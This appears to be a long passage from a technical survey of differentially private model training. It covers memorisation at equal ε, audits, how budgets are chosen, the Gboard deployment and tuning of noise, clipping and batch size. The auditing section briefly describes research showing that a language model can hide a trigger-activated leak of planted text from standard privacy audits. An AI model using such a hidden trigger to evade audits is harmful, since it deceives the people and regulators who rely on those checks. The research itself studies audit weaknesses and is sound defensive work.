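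For Enron, the secrets were 13 strings, such as an employee's signature with telephone numbers. One score is the length of the secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it, so a higher score means stronger memorisation. For TOFU, the secrets were the genres of 52 of the dataset's authors, and the score is the share of these authors whose genre appears in at least one of ten sampled answers.

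At ε = 8, some Llama-2-7b models revealed more than 80% of the genres and others almost none. These models were trained on an enlarged TOFU in which each record appears with three paraphrases. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the pre-trained model scored 13.5%, but luck can't explain a spread that wide. Random seeds also contributed, though less than the configurations did. For the smaller GPT-2 at ε = 8, the standard deviation of the Enron score was 0.41 across configurations and 0.19 across seeds. At ε = 1, both were 0.06.

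Hu and colleagues then regressed the scores on the logarithms of the three settings. A larger coefficient means that doubling the setting raises memorisation more. The two columns use different scores, so the sizes of their coefficients are not comparable.

| Setting | GPT-2 small on Enron, ε = 4 | Llama-2-7b on TOFU, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

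All six effects are positive and statistically significant. The usual advice for improving accuracy at a fixed ε is to raise these same settings, so the gain in accuracy often comes with more memorisation.

From the regressions Hu and colleagues derived three rules for predicting which of two models with the same ε memorises less:

1. If one model has a lower batch size, number of steps or learning rate, and neither of the other two settings is higher, choose that model.
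2. If batch size × steps and the learning rate are the same, choose the larger batch and fewer steps.
3. If batch size × steps × learning rate is the same, choose the lower learning rate.

The rules beat random guessing in almost every combination of model, dataset and ε. Hu and colleagues also used them to pick one model from a pool of models that met a minimum accuracy, applying rule 3 first, then rule 2, then rule 1. If several remained, the team chose the least accurate. The models picked this way memorised much less than the most accurate models in the pool. The regressions assume a simple linear relation, which Hu and colleagues treat as exploratory, so the rules are safer for ranking candidates than for predicting how much a model will leak.

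Rule 2 seems to conflict with Kaissis and colleagues' finding that vulnerability is more sensitive to q than to T. But they varied q more than twentyfold and T less than threefold, which may explain part of the difference. They also measured the worst case for an attacker who sees all the gradients, whereas Hu and colleagues prompted finished models.

### Where the differences in memorisation come from

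Two runs with the same σ, q and T have the same privacy profile whatever their learning rates, because scaling a noisy gradient is post-processing. Differences between profiles therefore can't explain the effect of the learning rate. Someone who sees the noisy gradients learns the same from both runs, but someone who sees only the final weights may learn different amounts, because a higher rate adds more of each gradient to them. Hu and colleagues suggest that the finished models may have different true values of ε, all below the reported one, but no accountant can yet compute these for deep networks.

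The privacy unit also matters. Hu and colleagues' guarantee covers one email, but each of their Enron secrets appears in 24 to 925 emails. Under the group formula given earlier, ε = 8 per email becomes ε = 192 for 24 emails, which rules out practically nothing. The TOFU guarantee likewise covers one question and answer, although several records mention each author's genre. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that it matters less for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is safe.

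Repetition also helps explain why larger batches and longer runs memorise more at the same ε. If a piece of text contributes a similar gradient in every batch, its total contribution grows as T, while the total noise grows as σ√T, so the ratio between them is proportional to √T/σ. In the three runs with ε = 4 in the first table, √T/σ is 15, 23 and 31, so a repeated string's contribution is about twice as large relative to the noise in the longest run as in the shortest. DP-SGD is designed to learn patterns that many records share, and it treats a telephone number at the bottom of 900 emails like any other shared pattern.

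*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also reports that extraction rises sharply as sensitive text appears more often in the fine-tuning data, but the number of repetitions at which this happens varies substantially between models and training runs.

*VaultGemma* reports a more reassuring result for a model pre-trained with a small ε per sequence. The test prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50 exactly. It detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. However, a test that requires an exact match of 50 tokens could miss a short secret such as a telephone number.

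### Can ε certify a model?

Hu and colleagues conclude that ε can't serve as a certificate. Suppose a regulator tests one model with ε = 4, finds that it reveals little, and therefore accepts every model with ε of 4 or less. Another developer could meet that standard while training with more steps and a higher learning rate, and release a model that memorises far more.

All of these results are consistent with the guarantee, which limits how much a model can leak about one privacy unit. Models differ in how far below that limit they fall. At ε = 1, the limit is low enough to be useful whatever the batch size or learning rate, but at ε = 8 it is so high that actual protection depends almost entirely on the other settings. A certificate at ε = 8 would have to cover those settings too.

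A certificate can also depend on how hard the secret is to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a rule for mechanisms with δ = 0. If an attacker may submit m guesses, the chance of extracting a secret stays below τ, for any τ up to one half, when the secret's min-entropy is at least

ε·log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ) bits.

Min-entropy measures how hard the most likely value is to guess. For ε = 8, ten guesses and a 1% risk, the rule requires about 21.5 bits. A random seven-digit number has about 23 bits, which is enough, but a choice among 30 genres has at most 5, so the rule doesn't guarantee protection even for an author whose genre appeared in just one record. DP-SGD has a positive δ, so the 21.5-bit threshold is only a guide for real runs.

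### Can an audit identify the leakier model?

Audits may not rank models by what they reveal any better than ε does. An audit tries to detect planted records and converts its success into a lower bound on ε. Hu and colleagues audited GPT-2 models trained with seven configurations, each with several seeds. At a reported ε of 8, the rank correlation between the audited ε and memorisation was −0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When memorisation was measured by the most memorised secret instead of the average, the correlation was −0.29. Seven configurations are too few to establish a negative relation, but the results give no sign that the audit finds the models that memorise most.

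The audit's estimate instead tended to be higher for better models, with a correlation of −0.71 between the estimate and the loss on unseen emails. When Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003, memorisation rose, but the audited ε and the model's accuracy fell. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), by contrast, the learning rate had no substantial effect on the estimates of three auditing methods at a claimed ε of 8.

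Che and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch can be complete. Most such audits use the probability that a model assigns to each word of a planted record, given the words before it. Che and colleagues construct one model that remembers a record by this measure but can't be made to reveal it, and another that reveals a record although the measure detects nothing. In tests on billion-parameter language models, a single prompt containing a reserved trigger recovered the planted text word for word, while standard audits found no leak. A dishonest developer could hide a leak this way, but doing so requires control of the training run, so the result doesn't show how ordinary fine-tuning behaves.

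An honest developer can also lower the audited ε without changing the provable one. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses the privately trained model to score each training example and filter out outliers during training. An example's score depends on other examples only through that model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the original ε still holds. With filtering, audits that tried to detect a single planted image from the finished model returned ε values close to zero, and the model lost little accuracy.

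Modi and colleagues propose the audited lower bound on ε as a separate target for designers, but warn that it does not guarantee protection against attacks outside the test suite. Either the filtered models have a true ε well below the provable one, or the audits miss leakage that a better attack would find. Their experiments do not yet distinguish between these explanations.

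## Which budget should be chosen, and what have organisations chosen?

In most published advice, an ε of at most 1 counts as strong protection, and up to 10 is tolerable for machine-learning models. Organisations that publish their budgets have mostly chosen values between 2 and 17. None of these numbers follows from a theorem. Two organisations can also report the same ε but provide very different protection, if one hides a single day of a person's activity and the other hides everything that person contributed.

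### Rules of thumb

Ponomareva and colleagues sort budgets into three tiers and advise developers to aim for the lowest ε achievable. They call an ε of at most 1 strong and an ε of at most 10 reasonable. Above 10, they do not accept the guarantee alone as evidence of anonymity, and suggest attack tests or removing sensitive data before training. The tiers assume that the guarantee covers everything one user contributed, under add-or-remove or zero-out. A run with an ε of 10 under either definition could have an ε of up to 20 under replace-one. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 covers one sequence of text, so it can't be placed in a tier without knowing how many sequences each person wrote.

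The ceiling of ε = 10 is the hardest part of the tiers to justify. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal", and they defend it with the budgets used in earlier deployments and the accuracy that academic models reached. It therefore reflects what developers found practical. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) keeps the same tiers for synthetic data and calls the guarantee above 10 "vacuous" on its own, although the mathematics has no threshold at 10. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* objects to any fixed threshold, since two datasets released with the same ε are likely to differ in how vulnerable they are.

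For δ, the usual rule is a value well below 1/N. NIST (2023) also suggested 10⁻⁵ in its draft guidance as a common value for comparing guarantees. The two rules conflict for any dataset with more than 100,000 records. For DP-SGD, the choice of δ mostly affects which ε the developer reports.

### Official advice

NIST finalised its guidance in March 2025 as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In the 2023 draft, NIST wrote that ε ≤ 1 "provides strong real-world privacy in most cases". For values between 1 and 20, which many deployments had used, it found that the effect on real privacy depended heavily on the situation. Few trained models meet ε ≤ 1 and most fall in the higher range, so the draft's advice is vaguest for the budgets most common in training.

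European regulators have not set a privacy budget. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, published its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a draft for consultation. Under the draft, data are anonymous, and EU data-protection law no longer applies to them, if the likelihood that anyone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use is insignificant. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the draft does not mention differential privacy, and they know of no data-protection authority that has set values for its parameters.

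The draft contains a test close to the definition of differential privacy. To check whether an inference depends on a person's data, an assessor may compare two versions of a release, one made with that person's records and one without, and ask whether an observer's beliefs would differ significantly. Nobody has said how large ε can be before the difference counts as significant. The comparison also removes all of a person's records, so a guarantee for single training examples covers less than the regulator's test.

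### Pricing the harm

Two older proposals derive ε from consequences. Jaewoo Lee and Chris Clifton suggested in 2011 that a data owner should first decide how confident an attacker may become. In the simplest case, the attacker starts with n equally likely candidates for the hidden person and must not become more than ρ sure of any one of them. The largest permissible ε is then

ln((n − 1)ρ / (1 − ρ)).

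With 1,000 candidates and a 10% ceiling on the attacker's certainty, ε may be as high as 4.7. But at the same ε, an attacker who has already narrowed the list to two people could become 99% sure. The method needs an assumption about what the attacker knows, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it doesn't need one. The attack-based calibration described earlier has a similar weakness, because someone has to choose the attack.

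In 2014, Justin Hsu and others proposed an economic method for choosing ε. Suppose a person who stays out of a study has a 5% chance that an insurer will raise their premium by $1,000, an expected loss of $50. Under ε-differential privacy, joining multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, so it adds at most (e^ε − 1) × $50 to the expected loss. The organiser can pay each participant that amount, and picks an ε that keeps the payments within the study's funds and the results accurate enough.

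| ε | Most that joining can add to the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5 |
| 1 | $86 |
| 2 | $319 |
| 3 or more | $950, the whole of the remaining risk |

The calculation is no longer informative at ε = 3, because the bound then allows the harm to be certain. It also requires a price and a baseline probability for every harm that matters. That is feasible for a survey with paid volunteers, but people whose emails or medical scans are used for training rarely negotiate payment.

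### Letting accuracy decide

Many developers choose the lowest ε at which the model is still accurate enough. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) does this openly for a model trained across hospitals. The model's predictions were typically no better than chance below ε = 1, so the paper settled on an ε of about 13.4 and described 10 to 15 as the operational "sweet spot". It argues that the realistic threat is a server that reconstructs inputs, and that stricter budgets guard against adversaries with unlimited computing power. The second claim is wrong, because the membership test described earlier takes one subtraction and one inner product per step, which any laptop can do.

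Accuracy also depends on the amount of data at least as much as on ε. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an image classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet that reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 76.8% without privacy. They argue that developers should ask how much data and computation a good model needs at a reasonable ε, instead of whether differential privacy "works". A developer who sets ε to reach a target accuracy will give the loosest budget to the smallest dataset. That may be a registry of patients with a rare disease, who have the most to lose. The practice can be defended, because an inaccurate medical model also harms people, but the resulting ε depends on how large the dataset is and ignores how sensitive it is.

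### One record or one person

In its draft, NIST considered the privacy unit more important than ε in many ways, and recommended protecting whole users by default. Its example is a coffee stand that sold 632 lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. A guarantee per purchase hides whether that customer bought 610 or 611 lattes, but may not hide whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

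The same thing happens in training. If a run has ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per example and a person contributed k examples, the group formula given earlier multiplies ε by k and raises δ even faster. The last two columns of the table instead assume a full-batch run that behaves like a Gaussian release with μ = 0.5, which has the same ε and δ for one example. In the worst case, k examples move the gradient sum k times as far, so μ becomes 0.5k.

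| Examples from one person | ε, group formula | δ, group formula | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian release | Highest accuracy of a membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.001 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 5 | 10 | above 1, so no guarantee | 13 | 89% |
| 20 | 40 | above 1, so no guarantee | 92 | almost 100% |

For a person with 20 examples, a guarantee of ε = 2 per example amounts to ε = 40 only if the per-example δ is tiny, which is why Ponomareva and colleagues start their illustration from δ = 10⁻²⁴. At an ordinary δ, the guarantee offers this person practically no protection.

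The last column is a worst case, in which all 20 gradients point the same way, as they nearly would for 20 copies of one email signature. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the combined shift would be about √20, or 4.5, times that of one example, and a membership test could reach 87% accuracy. The gradients from a real person's examples fall somewhere between these two cases.

The simpler of two ways to protect the person directly is to cap each person's contribution at k records, discard the rest, and scale the noise up by k. TensorFlow's privacy statement includes a user-level guarantee if the developer supplies such a cap, but only with RDP accounting, because its method for numerical accounting can be too pessimistic. Raising the cap keeps more data but requires more noise.

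The other way changes the training step. The program samples people instead of examples, computes one update from all of a sampled person's data, clips that update to length C, and adds noise of σC to the sum of the updates. Removing a person then changes the sum by at most C, whether they contributed one record or a thousand. The privacy accounting now counts people instead of records, so the dataset is effectively smaller. A million records from 50,000 people count as 50,000 units, and a batch of 1,000 units is 2% of the dataset, compared with 0.1% when the units are records. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the same ε can then require up to twenty times the noise multiplier.

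Organisations often compromise by limiting the guarantee to a period of time. A guarantee per user per day protects what someone did on Tuesday, but not a commute they repeat every weekday. At ε = 2 per day, the budgets can add up to 60 over a 30-day month.

For text, the privacy unit may depend on the sequence length, which developers choose for other reasons. DP-SGD on a language model protects one row of the batch, so each guarantee covers more text when sequences are longer. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the same ε and δ give substantially different guarantees at 32 tokens and at 128.

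### Published budgets

The table lists releases with a public ε. An empty cell means the value was not published with ε in the source. Ponomareva and colleagues collected the first four rows, except for the δ of the Spanish keyboard model, which follows from its reported zCDP figure (explained below).

| Release | ε | δ | Unit | Neighbouring relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, demonstration data for the 2020 census | 12.2 | | one person | |
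| Facebook, statistics on users' movements | 2 | | one user's day | |
| Apple, usage data from phones and computers | 2 to 16 | | one user's day | add or remove |
| Google, Spanish next-word model for the Gboard keyboard | 8.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | one device | zero-out |
| Google, English Gboard model, 2026 test | about 4.1 (converted from zCDP) | 10⁻¹⁰ | one device | |

Facebook's release has the lowest ε but is not necessarily the most private. Its budget renews each day, whereas the keyboard models' budgets cover a device's part in the whole training run. Someone who appears in Facebook's data for a week could accumulate an ε of 14, more than the Census Bureau's figure. Microsoft has described a budget for an intermediate period, ε = 4 for everything a user contributes in six months, without naming a product that uses it.

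Even a single organisation's ε needs context. Figures for the 2020 US census include 12.2 for the demonstration data, 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the state-level data discussed earlier, and 17.14 in the cardiovascular study. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* reports that the Census Bureau first tried values between 0.25 and 8 and found the results too inaccurate. A developer who cites the census to justify ε = 13 for a neural network is comparing the network with a table of population counts, usually under a different unit of privacy.

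### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for phones, suggests and corrects words with language models trained on what people type. Google launched a differentially private model for Spanish in February 2022. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) explains that the team protected all of a user's examples together because a person types many sentences, and protecting each one separately might not stop the model from memorising that person's data.

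Google reports these budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the Rényi divergence of order α between its two output distributions is at most ρα, for every α above 1. One number ρ therefore limits the divergence at all orders at once. For a Gaussian release, ρ = μ²/2, and the ρ values of successive releases add. A standard conversion to an ordinary budget is

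ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The definition of zCDP has no δ, so whoever converts ρ to ε chooses one. NIST's draft therefore advised organisations to publish ρ alongside any converted figure. The exact formula for Gaussian releases gives slightly smaller values of ε than this conversion. It reproduces the figures in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), where the launched models range from ρ = 0.25 (ε = 4.49) to ρ = 1.86 (ε = 13.69), both at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

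Gboard uses an algorithm called DP-FTRL instead of ordinary DP-SGD, because Google cannot draw random batches of phones. A phone takes part only when it is charging, on Wi-Fi and otherwise available. DP-FTRL correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise in the running total. Its privacy budget depends on how many rounds one phone joins and how far apart those rounds are.

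On 2 October 2026 Google announced a training system that controls both. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system first collects encrypted data from phones and then trains on servers, where a program can schedule every contribution. In a test on an English model, one pass through 11.8 million uploads in batches of 6,500 took about 1,800 rounds, so each phone contributed to at most three of the 5,000 rounds.

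| English model after 5,000 rounds | Previous system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that one phone joined | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two of its contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google then compared models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the new system had ρ = 0.215, while the English model in production had ρ = 0.641, recalculated for the same version of the algorithm to make the comparison fair. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

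At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values of ρ correspond to an ε of about 7.5 for the old model and 4.1 for the new one. ρ fell by two thirds but ε by less than half, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate could detect a given device's participation at most 12% of the time with the old model and 5% with the new one. Google kept the quality and lowered the budget by using more phones and spacing out their contributions, which is also the clearest answer to developers who say that accuracy forced their choice of ε.

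#### How outsiders can check it

Earlier Gboard users could, with effort, inspect the software on their own phones, but they had no way to see what Google's servers did. The new system runs on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide a program's memory from the machine's operator and can prove which code is running. The process has four steps:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the complete Python training program and fingerprints of the software that will run it.
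2. The phone checks that the policy and the key-management software appear in the log. It then encrypts its data and ties them to that policy.
3. The key-management service, itself in a trusted environment, gives decryption keys only to software that matches the policy.
4. The program trains and releases noisy results. Anyone can read it in the log, including the line that sets its limit. An example policy stops the run if its computed ρ exceeds 0.58.

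The system also handles crashes, which can weaken privacy without anyone noticing. If a program restarted from an old save and repeated a round with fresh noise, Google would hold two noisy versions of the same result and could average them to reduce the noise. The key-management service therefore lets a run resume only from a point saved after its last release.

Outsiders can confirm only some of these protections. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted environments have known security weaknesses. Phones now upload encrypted training data, whereas the old system received only model updates, so protection from Google depends heavily on the trusted hardware. Google can also see which encrypted uploads enter each round, so the accounting includes no benefit from random sampling. Daly and colleagues expect that hiding this information would lower the provable budget at the same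 noise.

### Registries and labels

Most organisations publish far less. In 2016, Dwork and others interviewed 11 people at seven organisations about their use of differential privacy. They proposed a public Epsilon Registry where each deployment would record its budget, its unit and the reasons for choosing them. Several partial versions now exist, including one by Oblivious with the open-source project OpenDP, and an informal list by Damien Desfontaines. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) find in *We Need a Standard* that these registries still do not always state the unit clearly. In one case, an unclear description of the unit led researchers to conclude that a release was less private than it was, and its developers had to publish a clarification.

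Dibia and colleagues propose a standard label modelled on food nutrition labels. Between May and August 2024, they interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations, asking first which facts a label needs and then which values are normal. The experts agreed that ε, δ and the unit are essential. They also raised the deployment model (who holds the raw data and adds the noise), accuracy, and the results of empirical privacy tests. They agreed less about which values are normal for some of these parameters. The small sample came mainly from the researchers' own network and the OpenDP mailing list, so it reflects people who already build or study these systems.

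A mock-up of the label, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, lists a total budget of ε = 2.0, the remaining budget, the budget each query uses and a δ of 10⁻⁷. It marks only values of ε above 20 as "non-ideal". No budget in the table of published releases would be marked, yet at ε = 20 the definition allows an outcome to become 485 million times more likely. A label for a trained model would also need σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, since runs with the same ε and δ can differ in how much they reveal.

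## How are the noise, clipping norm, batch size and number of steps tuned?

Developers rarely pick σ directly. They choose the budget, the batch size and the number of steps, and an accountant then returns the smallest σ that fits. The usual order is:

1. Fix the privacy unit, ε and δ.
2. Work out how many gradients the hardware can compute, and split that total between the batch size B and the number of steps T. Most advice favours the largest affordable batch.
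3. Solve for σ with the bisection search described earlier.
4. Keep σ fixed, and tune the learning rate and the clipping norm C.

The developer must choose the number of steps T in advance, because the noise multiplier σ depends on it. A run that stops early uses less than its privacy budget, and one that continues past T exceeds it. The learning rate and clipping norm C don't affect the ε of a single run, but comparing many runs on private data uses additional privacy budget.

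### Why a larger batch helps

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the batch size, so each coordinate of the averaged gradient carries noise with standard deviation σC/B. Although privacy depends on σ, learning depends on σ/B, which *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the noise-batch ratio. The average also varies with which examples are in the batch, but in most practical runs the added noise matters more.

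The table shows the benefit of a larger batch at a constant budget of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for a million examples and 10,000 steps. The values of σ come from the RDP formula and the 2020 conversion given earlier. The last column gives the length of the whole noise vector for a model with a million parameters. The averaged gradient can't be longer than C.

| Batch size B | Passes through the data | σ | σ/B | Length of the noise |
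|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.0057 | 5.7C |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.00071 | 0.71C |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 | 0.00023 | 0.23C |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 21.6 | 0.00022 | 0.22C |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 215 | 0.00022 | 0.22C |

Going from 100 to 1,000 examples per batch raises σ by only a quarter, so the noise on the average gradient falls eightfold. That takes the model from noise larger than any possible gradient to a fair chance of learning. The noise stops falling soon after the batch size passes 10,000, because σ then has to rise in proportion to it. McKenna and colleagues put the turning point at roughly N√(ε/T), which is about 14,000 here, a rule they take from Ponomareva and colleagues.

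#### When the compute is fixed

Each row of the table takes ten times as much computation as the one above it. If the developer can run only a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, and the largest batch is not necessarily the best choice. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, tested this by fine-tuning image classifiers for a fixed number of epochs. With epochs fixed, σ/B keeps falling as the batch grows to the full dataset, but full-batch training did worse than training with smaller batches.

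Cumulative noise, σ√T, was a better guide to batch size. At tight budgets it stayed nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes. This follows from the approximation μ ≈ q√T/σ, which holds when σ is well above 1. Rearranging gives σ√T ≈ qT/μ, where qT is the number of epochs, so for a fixed μ and number of epochs, cumulative noise barely depends on batch size. In that range a larger batch doesn't improve accuracy and leaves fewer steps. Rehn and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest batch whose cumulative noise is close to the minimum, provided the run still has enough steps. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the run needed about 20 steps. At looser budgets σ is smaller, the approximation fails, and larger batches do better again.

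### Choosing the clipping norm

Suppose a batch has 90 easy examples with gradients of length 1 and 10 hard ones with gradients of length 10. Before clipping, the hard examples contribute just over half of the summed gradient lengths. With a clipping norm of C = 1, they contribute a tenth, so the model learns mostly from examples it already handles well. With C = 10, no gradient is clipped, but the noise is ten times larger and can overwhelm the update. Lowering C therefore reduces the noise but biases the update toward the easy examples.

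The clipping norm C also interacts with the learning rate. If the program clips nearly every gradient, dividing C by k and multiplying the learning rate by k leaves the update almost unchanged. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) found this pattern over a wide range of values, though larger learning rates could make training less stable. Many programs now divide the clipped gradients by C, so the learning rate alone sets the size of each step.

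The same 2022 paper gives a way to find C that takes little compute. The developer trains without noise at several values of C, finds the threshold below which clipping starts to matter, keeps C near it, and then adds noise. This assumes that noise changes the gradients little, which Rehn and colleagues found is often untrue. When they tightened the privacy budget, the model learned less, more examples stayed hard, and gradient norms grew.

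That explains a conflict between theory and experiment. An earlier convergence bound implies that C should shrink as σ grows, in proportion to 1/σ³. In several of Rehn and colleagues' tests the best C was larger at small ε. They derive the C that minimises the squared error between the noisy clipped sum and the true sum of the gradients in a batch:

C* = (N · G) / (N · N + σ²d).

Here d is the number of trainable parameters, G is the sum of the gradients longer than C*, and N is the sum of the same gradients after shrinking each to length 1. For 1,000 examples whose gradients all have length 5 and point the same way, in a model with a million trainable parameters, the formula reduces to 5/(1 + σ²), so the best C is 2.5 at σ = 1 and 1 at σ = 2. But if the extra noise also leaves the gradients three times as long, the best C at σ = 2 is 3.

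Rehn and colleagues saw the effect on individual classes in SUN397, an unbalanced set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. When the task was hard, compared with C = 1, C = 0.1 helped the easy classes slightly and badly hurt the hard ones, while C = 42 hurt the easy classes a little and helped the hardest ones a great deal. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss these differences.

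Automatic clipping removes the need to choose the clipping norm C by scaling every example's gradient to about the same length, which amounts to using a tiny C and a larger learning rate. It roughly matched a tuned C on easier tasks and looser privacy budgets. It did clearly worse on SUN397 and on a small set of plant-disease photographs, especially at small ε. This is to be expected, since the method gives easy examples the same influence as hard ones.

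#### Letting C change during training

Gradient lengths change as a model learns, so a clipping norm C that works early in training may not work later. Adaptive clipping adjusts C during training. The common version counts how many gradients in the batch are shorter than C, then raises C if their share is below a fixed target, such as half, and lowers it if the share is above.

The count comes from private data, so it needs noise too. Suppose the privacy accounting allows σ = 1, and the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the count. One example changes the count by at most 1. The gradient sum and the count together must not reveal more than a single release at σ = 1, so the noise multiplier for the gradients, σ_g, must satisfy 1/σ_g² + 1/10² = 1. This gives σ_g = 1.005, or half a percent more gradient noise. In a batch of 10,000, the noise in the count is then about 0.1%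 of the batch size. In a batch of 100, the noise would have to be about 2 for the count to be useful, and σ_g would rise to 1.15.

Adaptive clipping does not remove the bias that clipping causes. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, prove that clipping at a quantile has a bias similar to that of a constant threshold, and that a suitable schedule for the quantile and the step size reduces it. Adaptive clipping can also shrink C too far, so Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, set a lower bound on C. The bound raised accuracy on the class with the lowest accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping without one, and by more than 5 over a constant C.

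Other methods use more information than a single count. In *DC-SGD*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) release a private histogram of gradient lengths and choose C from it. They report 10.62% higher accuracy than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 and tuning up to nine times faster. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a controller that sets C from the model's weights. These are already private outputs, so the adjustment is post-processing and uses no extra privacy budget.

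Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlaClip*, get the information from the gradient release itself. A gradient of length 0.6C leaves room to spare, because the program could attach extra entries of total length 0.8C and the extended vector would still have length C (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). SlaClip uses this slack as follows:

1. Clip each gradient as usual.
2. Attach K extra entries whose values depend on how far the gradient falls short of C. The illustrated version has K = 5, with bins at fifths of C.
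3. Sum the extended gradients and add the usual noise to every entry.
4. Read the extra entries as a noisy, five-bin distribution of gradient lengths, and use it to move C.

With SlaClip, one example still changes the sum by at most C, so ε is the same as for DP-SGD with the same σ, q and T. Unlike the fixed 50% rule, SlaClip changes its target share during training, which matters when many gradients become tiny late in a run. At matched budgets, it was best or second-best among the private methods in every setting Zou and colleagues tested. It was also less sensitive to the starting value of C. These rankings don't show how large its margin is over a carefully tuned constant C, and the learning rate still needs tuning.

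### Adam or plain DP-SGD

Most large private runs use DP-Adam. It clips and adds noise exactly as DP-SGD does, then passes the noisy gradient to Adam, an optimiser that sets each parameter's step size based on the recent size of its gradients. That last stage is post-processing, so the choice of optimiser doesn't affect ε.

Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, analyse how much the choice of optimizer affects accuracy. As a simpler stand-in for DP-Adam, they use DP-SignSGD, which takes only the direction from the noisy gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The effect depends on whether the developer retunes for each privacy budget.

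| | Plain DP-SGD | DP-SignSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that remains because of noise, settings unchanged | grows as 1/ε² | grows as 1/ε |
| Speed of convergence, settings unchanged | doesn't depend on ε | proportional to ε |
| Best learning rate | proportional to ε | almost independent of ε |

Suppose a developer tunes at ε = 8 and then has to rerun at ε = 2 with the same settings. The loss due to noise rises sixteenfold with DP-SGD and fourfold with DP-SignSGD. If the gradients vary little between batches, DP-SGD is better above some threshold ε and DP-SignSGD is better below it. If they vary a lot, DP-SignSGD is better at every ε. If the developer retunes the learning rate for each ε, the two methods reach comparable results even when ε is very small.

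At small ε, the main advantage of adaptive methods is therefore that they are easier to tune, and a developer who can search learning rates thoroughly has little reason to prefer them. Experiments with logistic regression on text data confirmed the predicted scaling, and DP-Adam followed the same pattern as DP-SignSGD. It is less clear whether the threshold matters for a large network.

### Starting from a public model

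Many developers start with a network already trained on public data and fine-tune it on the private data with DP-SGD. The network already has useful features, so it needs fewer noisy steps. The developer can also freeze most of the parameters, which shortens the noise vector because its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters being trained. Rehn and colleagues trained only 0.5–1.5% of each network's parameters. At the same σ and C, training 1% of the parameters makes the noise vector a tenth as long as training all of them.

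*VaultGemma* objects to this practice because private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The model still retains whatever it memorised in pretraining, and the label "private" may give users false confidence, particularly when anyone can download the weights and probe them. *VaultGemma* adds that public web-scale data can contain sensitive personal information even after filtering. GPT-J-6B, which reproduced hundreds of real email addresses in the test described earlier, would probably still reproduce many of them after private fine-tuning on other data.

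None of this weakens the guarantee for the fine-tuning data. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model with DP-SGD does protect its patients, as long as it says that the guarantee covers only the hospital's records. But the guarantee fails for any private record that was also in the pretraining data. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by fine-tuning GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that appeared after the model's training data ended.

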